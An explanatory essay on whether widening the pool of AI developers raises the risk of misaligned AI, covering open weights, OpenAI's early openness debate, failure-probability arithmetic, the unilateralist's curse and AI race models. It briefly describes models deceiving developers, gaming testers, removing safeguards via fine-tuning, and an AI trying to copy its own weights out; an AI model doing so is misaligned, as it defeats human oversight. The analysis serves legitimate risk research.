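# Does widening the pool of people working on AI raise or lower the risk of a badly aligned system?

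## What does widening the pool mean, and who has argued about it?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it is safer to have many people or few working on the technology. One side holds that each additional group building AI systems adds to the chance that a careless or inexperienced one will build something dangerous. Some also worry about brain enhancement (any method of raising human intelligence, including genetic selection, gene editing, implants and drugs) because it would make more people capable of the work. The other side holds that wide participation exposes flaws a small group would miss and keeps any one group from holding too much power. The argument became a public quarrel in December 2015, when the founders of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, announced that they wanted to spread AI as widely as possible.

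Both sides talk about "more people working on AI", but the phrase covers several quite different activities. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about how developers build and release AI systems.

### Training, fine-tuning and release

Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, programs that produce text in response to a request. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages in making one. Developers first run vast amounts of text through the model, which learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output for a given input. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more likely. In the second stage, developers train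 the model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out what it does.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, and a criminal might use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. Either job costs far less than the original training, which can cost billions of dollars for advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The frontier consists of the few organisations that can afford such training and their most capable systems at a given time.

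A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let users send requests over the internet. It can then filter the requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can run or change the model on their own machines. This is called open weights, and it usually falls short of full open source because the developer may keep back the training data and source code. Seger and colleagues stress that publication cannot be reversed, since users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. There are also arrangements in between, some of them fragile. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. About a week later, the weights were on a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*,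 2023).

### Misalignment, and the word "psychopathic"

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend or that harm people. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that gain power from AI to use it for the common good. A model that deceives its developers is a failure of control. Making models more obedient would not prevent a political failure, such as an owner using an obedient model to oppress people.

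In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander gives Google Maps as an ordinary example of misalignment. After years of work by very good engineers, it still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff. Google fixes such faults when it hears of them, but Alexander fears systems powerful enough to resist being fixed. He argues that even if a clever system worked out that its makers had meant something else, knowing this would not by itself change what it was driven to do.

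A "psychopathic" machine is, loosely, a capable system that can model people well but gives their interests no weight. Alexander's phrase, an AI "with no concern for humans", comes close to this meaning. The term is not a clinical diagnosis and doesn't imply cruelty, hostility or a damaged emotional life. A route planner that sends a driver over a cliff is misaligned but not psychopathic, because it has no model of what people think or want. A system that did have such a model could also predict which answers its testers hoped to see.

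### Four kinds of widening

A larger pool may mean more rival projects at the frontier, where a project is one organisation or team that decides for itself how to build an AI system and how much care to take. This increases the number of independent decisions, though the number of people may hardly change. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) introduced OpenAI's first research director, Ilya Sutskever, as a deep-learning expert at Google. His move helped to create a new project without increasing the number of AI researchers. By contrast, over 1,000 volunteers, coordinated by the start-up Hugging Face, worked on a single project when they built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, in about a year.

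Widening the pool can also mean that more people are able to train or modify models, though most of them will never work on frontier models. Open weights and cheap computing help them, as do "no-code" tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that let customers build models without programming experience. Many of these people are inexperienced developers with little practice in testing what they build for dangerous behaviour. Their numbers can grow even when a laboratory withholds some of its work. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a description of a technique for imitating styles in generated images but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Eleven days later, one person had the technique running on Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, and published the result.

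Other people, including academics, auditors and independent testers, study and check systems without building them. A laboratory that opens its model to outsiders can have it inspected by a larger and more varied group than it could employ, on the assumption that more people will find more flaws. But it is hard to add only checkers, because close study often requires the weights, and anyone who has the weights can also modify the model. Supervised access, in which outsiders examine a model on the developer's own servers, keeps some of the benefit with less risk.

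Brain enhancement, which some authors call human intelligence amplification, differs from the other kinds of widening because it increases people's ability rather than the number of participants. People with enhanced brains might found a rival project, join an existing one, spend their lives looking for other people's mistakes, or take no interest in AI.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

Companies that favour widening the pool often say that they are democratising AI. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, told Daniel Filan on his podcast that she was frustrated with people who said they had democratised a model by open-sourcing it. She pointed out that publishing a model is one form of sharing models, which is one part of democratising AI development. Democratising development is in turn one of four meanings of "democratising AI" that she and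 her co-authors distinguish.

Democratising the *use* of AI means making it easier for a wide range of people to use the systems. Democratising *development* means helping more people contribute to designing and building them. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money made from AI, for example through taxes or a "windfall clause", by which a company promises to give away a share of its profits if they exceed something like 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about who may build or release what, and under which rules.

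Only involving more people in development widens the pool in the sense meant here. Development groups together rival projects, people who modify models and outside checkers. The scheme doesn't cover brain enhancement. More people can use AI without more people building it, although Filan observed that the line is fuzzy, because someone who works out a new way to use a product is developing it in a small way. Sharing the profits with everyone doesn't require more developers either, since one company could still do all the building.

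Governance is the sense most likely to conflict with the others. If the public decides, through a fair procedure, that a certain model is too dangerous to publish, that decision democratises governance but restricts development. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also be used to find new poisons. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from running it themselves, and a restricted laboratory could run it while the medicines still reached everyone who needed them. Seger and colleagues conclude that spreading use, development or profits is not good in itself, and that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

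### The quarrel over openness, 2015 to 2017

In May 2015 Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a lab that would build general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The messages were later made public and are compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

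OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015. The founding statement now on its website (OpenAI, 2015) describes AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The wording was originally "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced the press release with that qualification the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review quoted it a day later.

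Musk and Altman explained the idea to the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether they would be arming a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a single overwhelmingly powerful AI if it went wrong or a bad actor got control of it.

Alexander's essay appeared six days after the announcement. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, since anyone able to control a superhuman AI would already have solved the harder problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If they were otherwise equal, Dr. Amoral would win because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and give Dr. Good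 an advantage by joining him. Publishing everything would remove that advantage, and Alexander described the risk as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

He says his argument depends on two conditions. The first is a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability that is too fast for anyone to react to. The second is that AI is hard to control. He concedes that if progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many roughly equal AIs, the remaining question will be who controls them, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense.

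The essay reached OpenAI's leaders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted, sent Musk the link and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He restated Alexander's concern that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build a dangerous system. Sutskever did not dispute either condition. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI came closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after its creation, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing the right strategy for the time being, because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange became widely known only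 when OpenAI (2024) quoted from it to rebut Musk's legal claims.

The public wording moved in the same direction. OpenAI's founding statement was about spreading AI itself, but in June 2016 OpenAI (2016) gave its mission as building safe AI and spreading AI's *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible. In Seger's later terms, the laboratory was stepping back from democratising development. Hibbard (2016), by contrast, answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* by calling for open source AI and overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale projects.

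Bostrom's paper was already circulating that summer. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, lists it among the main contributions to the debate, and the journal *Global Policy* printed it in May 2017. Bostrom judged the near-term effects of openness mostly good, but he worried about the final stage before superhuman AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. If making a system safe takes six months of extra work once everything else is running, a developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one in a tight race may lose the lead to somebody less careful. Safety measures that slow a system down create the same problem. Bostrom also expected that a large enough pool of competitors would include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

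He granted that openness makes a small group less likely to gain control of the future. But he doubted Altman's picture of many AIs holding each other in check, because laboratories that build on the same published code may all end up with the same flaw. Openness might also speed up AI development, leaving less time for safety work or for slower kinds of preparation such as cognitive enhancement. He recommended partial openness, which would widen the pool without adding many rivals by letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

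A 2017 post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued more bluntly that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a comfortable enough lead to stop and check its work until OpenAI's founders gave it a credible competitor. This objection would apply even if OpenAI had published nothing.

By late 2026 the dispute had shifted from published research to published weights. Ergocun (2026) reported in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* that 25 firms, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed a letter in July calling openness one of the most important paths to safety. OpenAI backed the letter later, but its rival Anthropic did not sign, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander now calls himself neutral. He writes that he and other early critics had pictured AI as algorithms that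 could leak and turn anyone into a frontier lab, whereas people who download a model today can use it but not improve it. The dispute over weights is also mixed up with one about how much power a few frontier companies should hold.

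## Does each extra project add another chance of failure?

The simplest argument for keeping the pool small is that if every project might build a dangerous misaligned system by mistake, more projects mean more chances of that mistake. Competition may also push projects to take less care, but this argument would apply even if developers ignored each other.

### Independent attempts

Suppose that each of N projects has the same probability p of building a system that causes a catastrophe, and that the result at one project has no bearing on the results elsewhere. Each project then avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is what remains:

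1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 2% (an illustrative figure), the total risk is 9.6% for 5 projects and 64% for 50. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of projects. Each later project adds less, because a catastrophe may well have happened without it. A fifty-first project would add only 0.7 percentage points.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this reasoning against developers who defend a risky model by pointing out that others are building similar ones. Its author counts three to ten frontier developers, so each accounts for very roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much. The author concedes that this overstates one developer's contribution, because when two systems go wrong and either would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference.

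The answer also depends on which projects we count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes, in 37 countries, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Several of the programmes belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. If p is 2%, the total risk is 77% with 72 projects and 6% with only three frontier developers. But p can't be the same for every project, because at present training costs a small group, however careless, is much less likely than a frontier developer to build a system able to cause a catastrophe.

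### Projects that fail together

AI developers use similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose all projects use the same method, and there is a 2% chance that it produces misaligned systems. Then either every project fails or none does, so the risk is 2% whether there are five projects or fifty.

Real projects probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that affects every project, and each project also has a 1% chance of failing from its own mistake. With N projects, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^N. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

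| Number of projects | Separate mistakes only | Half separate, half shared | Shared mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 2% |

Even if projects have half their risk in common, fifty of them are about twenty times as dangerous as one. The number of projects stops mattering only when they share almost all their risk. Copying a method also doesn't make it safer. If the common method had a 30% chance of being flawed, the total risk would be 30% whether one project used it or fifty did.

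Developers' decisions about safety can also depend on each other. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. One release with weaker precautions could then raise p at several projects. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody has approved.

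Learning from failures lowers the total risk. *Safety Cases* (2024), which proposes ways for developers to justify the claim that a system is safe, calls 1 − (1 − p)^N a "naive model" of the risk from many AI systems running under one developer. If the developer caught one of them competently trying to copy its own weights to an outside machine, it would probably examine all similar systems more closely. In the extreme case, it would switch off everything until it had re-examined the case for safety. The total risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Suppose that fifty systems make attempts one after another, each with a 2% chance of success, and that the developer notices every failed attempt. The first attempt either succeeds or leads to a shutdown, so the total risk is 2% rather than the 64% given by the naive model.

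A single developer can adopt such a policy on its own, but fifty separate projects would each have to hear of the near miss, believe the account and respond to it.

### When the first success settles the outcome

Some writers expect the first superhuman system or its owners to be able to stop anyone else from building another. If they did, it would be a mistake to add up every project's chance of failure, because later attempts would never take place. The risk would instead be an average of the projects' individual risks, weighted by each project's chance of being first.

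If three projects each carry a 10% risk, the overall risk is 10% whichever one finishes first. If a careless fourth project joins with a 50% risk and a 5% chance of being first, the overall risk rises to 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50%, or 12%. Under the independent-attempts formula, the same project would have raised the risk from 27% to 64%.

A new project can also lower the overall risk. If the fourth project had a 2% risk and a one-in-four chance of being first, the overall risk would fall to 8%. The effect depends on whether the new project is safer than the projects it might beat, and only evidence about real developers can show how much they differ in care.

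These averages assume that somebody will succeed. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* drops that assumption. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of reaching a deadly level of capability and, if it does, a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough. With two developers, there is a 96% chance that at least one reaches that level and an 86.4% chance of doom. A third raises the chance of doom to 89.28%. By the same arithmetic, a single developer would give a 72% chance, so most of the danger comes with the first project. The post's author accepted the correction but noted that dividing the risk equally works better when each project's risk is small.

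However, the first system may not prevent later attempts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that spies may steal the winner's methods, others may discover them independently, or several developers may succeed at nearly the same time. Any of these could lead to the second, third and fourth attempts that the weighted average leaves out. Anyone who accepts the first-success case therefore has to explain both why the winner would get there first and how it would stop the others in time.

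### The unilateralist's curse

In the calculations so far, developers fail by accident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a different problem, which arises when people decide whether to do something risky. Suppose that twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the planet cools anyway. Something similar could happen if several laboratories discovered the same dangerous training technique and each had to decide whether to publish it.

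In the model, an action has a true value to the world, V\*, which nobody knows. Each actor estimates V\* with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose V\* is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor will then act only if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. In a group of five, the chance that everyone holds back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one actor goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten actors, at least one goes ahead 82% of the time. This happens even though every actor means well and none has a general bias towards optimism.

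The result depends heavily on how harmful the action is compared with the spread of opinion. If V\* is −2, only 2.3% of actors misjudge it, and at least one actor in a group of five does so 11% of the time. The curse is worst for actions that reasonable people disagree about. Rendall and colleagues expect this problem in AI because even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe. They warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everybody.

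Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that the people who valued it less may include everyone in the world with any interest in buying it. The idea is also linked to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about group decisions. If the members of a group are right more often than not and err independently, their average judgement tends to improve as the group grows, but their most optimistic judgement gets worse. A larger pool of AI developers could therefore make better decisions if they decided together and worse ones if any of them could act alone.

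The problem also arises when one actor can block something that needs everyone's agreement, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If halting a dangerous kind of training required every project to take part, each extra project would be another possible holdout.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption fits publishing a technique or releasing a particular set of weights, since the results hardly depend on who does it. It fits building an AI system less well, because a careful project and a careless one would build different systems.

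*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the name to a different situation, in which a developer thinks its own system would be safer than a rival's. The worse that developer expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to hurry. The most worried developer therefore moves first, whereas in the original model the first to move is the one who expects the least harm.

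### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to do this.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning to try to reach agreement. But they may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be dangerous. People also disagree even after seeing the same facts.

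Alternatively, each actor could correct its own estimate by asking how good the action is likely to be if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one example, good and bad actions are equally likely, and the typical error in an estimate is as large as the typical variation in true value. An actor should then go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. Actors who follow this rule avoid much of the loss without communicating, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation in practice.

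The remaining approach is to let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Actors can keep their opinions but must defer to a law, an established custom or a majority vote, or at least to their best guess of how a vote would go. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would work fairly well, because height is unrelated to optimism.

A vote is biased towards going ahead if it leaves out people who never acquired the means to take the action because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this bias, since it would exclude researchers who stayed away because they considered the work too dangerous. National laws would still leave each country free to act alone, and the country with the most favourable view of the action would be the most likely to allow it.

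The main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a passage where Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle might not have made history go better. Many advances came from people their contemporaries disapproved of. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet.

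Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that a vote which included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that earlier societies deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have offset that excess. This last reply is consistent with the model but weakens the principle as a general rule. Whether conformity would help in AI depends on whether developers are currently too timid or too bold, which the mathematics can't determine. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that modern science, which rewards people for being first, is much less timid than it was.

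### Many builders and Bostrom's urn

All these models begin with a given number of projects. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Asya Bergal considers a future in which that number suddenly becomes very large, and a great many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She considers this most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build and if progress depends more on better software than on bigger computers. It would also be more likely if individuals could soon afford much more computing power, and if organisations were bad at keeping their software secret. She based the scenario on what she saw in machine learning, where large organisations made most of the advances but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources.

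The high cost of frontier training makes the scenario less likely for now because it limits the number of builders, but that limit may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop superhuman AI on widely available hardware.

Bergal's title refers to an idea in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent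 small groups from doing forbidden things or solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The balls stand for inventions, so adding more AI projects doesn't put more black balls in the urn, though it may speed up the drawing. The number of people involved matters more once a black ball is out. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to use one, but in a large population they could still destroy hundreds of cities. By contrast, if a physics experiment had a hidden flaw that destroyed the planet the first time anyone ran it, one laboratory could do as much damage as a thousand.

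The risk also depends on how much damage a single success can do. Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear device, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after one release. AGI in the hands of many builders could be worse than either in one respect, because builders who didn't know how to make their systems safe could do the damage without wanting to hurt anyone.

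A commenter in the forum discussion *The vulnerable world hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, but acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't say it is. The independent-attempts formula can give the same impression. With p fixed at 10%, ten projects bring the total risk to 65%, and the total approaches 100% as more are added. But p may fall as developers learn. If the first project had a 10% risk and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 19% however many projects followed.

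### Could good systems contain a bad one?

Supporters of wide participation can also deny that one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If Altman was right that many AIs would keep a bad one in check, each extra project adds a system that could help contain a bad one, as well as another chance of failure.

Adding projects can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe or one aligned system is enough to prevent it. If five independent projects each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned system, the risk of catastrophe is 67% under the first assumption. Under the second, catastrophe requires all five to fail, so the risk is 0.03%. With a single project, the risk would be 20% under either assumption.

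Shared flaws also have opposite effects in the two cases. If one bad system is enough to cause failure, shared flaws lower the risk because there are fewer separate mistakes to make. If safety depends on having one good system, it is better for projects to use different methods, so that a single flaw doesn't ruin all of them. The risk would return to 20% if five projects all copied one method with a 20% chance of being flawed.

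Containment will probably work against some dangers and not others. Bergal worries that people might build safe AGI first and still be unable to use it to protect themselves from unsafe systems built soon afterwards. A defender may have to guard everything, because an attacker with a deadly enough germ needs to succeed only once. Even partial containment would help. If good systems stopped nine out of ten failures, fifty projects with a 2% risk each would carry a total risk of about 10% instead of 64%. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to develop AI in ways that favour defenders, but say more research is needed on whether and how this can be done.

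## Do more competitors make everyone less careful?

The calculations so far mostly used a fixed chance of failure for each project. But a project with rivals may skip tests it would have run without them, in which case a newcomer also makes the existing projects more dangerous. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races. In most of these models, competitors take less care when there are more of them, though the size of the effect, and occasionally its direction, depends on what they know about each other and how much a small lead is worth.

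### A race between n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

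A team that abandons all its precautions adds one point to its score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by being slightly more reckless, but if μ is 10, recklessness can close only a small part of a large gap in skill.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

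Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. All teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same s. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected benefit is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

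s = μ/(en)

and a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

With e = μ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the expected harm to the team from that cut is smaller when there are more rivals, because the cut makes only the team's own victory more dangerous, and in a crowded race the team would probably have lost anyway.

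These figures assume extreme hostility. If hostility (e) is 0.5 and μ is still 1, two teams take every precaution, but the risk rises to 33% with three teams and 60% with five. If e is 0, extra teams make no difference, because no team gains by beating the others.

### When each team knows its own strength

In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The most capable team always wins in equilibrium, so a team's chance of winning is the chance that all n − 1 rivals are weaker, (x/μ)^(n−1). A cut of ε in safety raises this chance by

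ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1))

where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger rivals also take more precautions, which bunches the scores together and makes it easier to overtake someone. As before, the benefit is se times the extra chance of winning, and the cost is ε times the chance the team already had. If safety is proportional to capability, so that s(x) = kx, the two are equal when ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. This gives

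s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. Teams with a capability of at least en − e + 1 take every precaution, and weaker teams cut corners. Averaging 1 − s(x) over the capabilities that the winner might have gives the total risk. It is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below the threshold, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ = 4, it lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in the second case, and the winner is weak only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as more teams join.

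At μ = 4 this is only part of the explanation. Extra rivals also raise the threshold below which a team cuts corners, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five, so the winner cuts corners in 24% of five-team races, compared with 14% of two-team races. But when the winner of a five-team race does cut corners, it is usually close to the threshold and cuts only a little. The average chance of disaster in those cases is one in six, compared with one in three when there are two teams, so the overall risk is lower with five. At μ = 10, where skill matters even more, the earlier explanation is enough, because the winner falls below the threshold in 0.2% of five-team races, compared with 2.3% of two-team races.

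The reversal is a narrow exception. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, and by then the risk with two teams has fallen to about 5%.

### When everyone's strength is public

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the two most capable teams, separated by a gap Δ, matter. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about s − Δ, the probability that its AI works, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, and the runner-up no longer has a reason to overtake.

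The average gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams join, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth of μ with five. The leader of a larger field therefore has less room for precautions. The table shows the disaster risk in all three cases when e is 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
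| Their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

### Dividing resources or adding to them

The teams in this model receive their capability by chance and spend nothing on it, whereas real firms have to fund both speed and safety from the same budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom" but slows the firm down.

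They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative even for the firm that achieves it, yet firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that this is because a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a different model and calls these conditions the "suicide region". Its conclusion contradicts the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe should make everyone hold back.

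AGI always arrives sooner when every firm has more to spend. If there are few firms, the extra money can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of it on precautions, but once the number of firms exceeds the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

A newcomer with its own investors and computers adds a rival without taking anything from the existing firms, so the case of a fixed pool doesn't apply. Gan (2026) models this kind of entry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each laboratory has its own computing power and decides how much of it to use to make its AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but it also delays the rewards and reduces the laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

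In Gan's main version, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger to exceed a hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. N matters because each laboratory takes account of only 1/N of the danger it adds and has N − 1 rivals to take the prize from. Someone choosing one speed for the whole industry would accept the delay at a hurdle of r, because one of the laboratories would win the prize either way.

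With Gan's figures, the industry-wide hurdle is 0.25% a month, but a racing laboratory's hurdle is 5.0% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. As a result, two laboratories use 11% of their computing power for capability research, three use 50%, and four use the maximum of 95%. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth laboratory makes no difference because the other four already use the maximum.

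The increase in risk comes entirely from how the laboratories behave, because Gan scales the danger so that adding laboratories would not change the total if they all kept to the same speed. In another version, each laboratory carries its own fixed amount of danger. Laboratories may then slow down when a fourth joins, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one laboratory to five.

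The percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would use half their computing power for research. Halving κ lowers the risk with three laboratories to 49%. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output.

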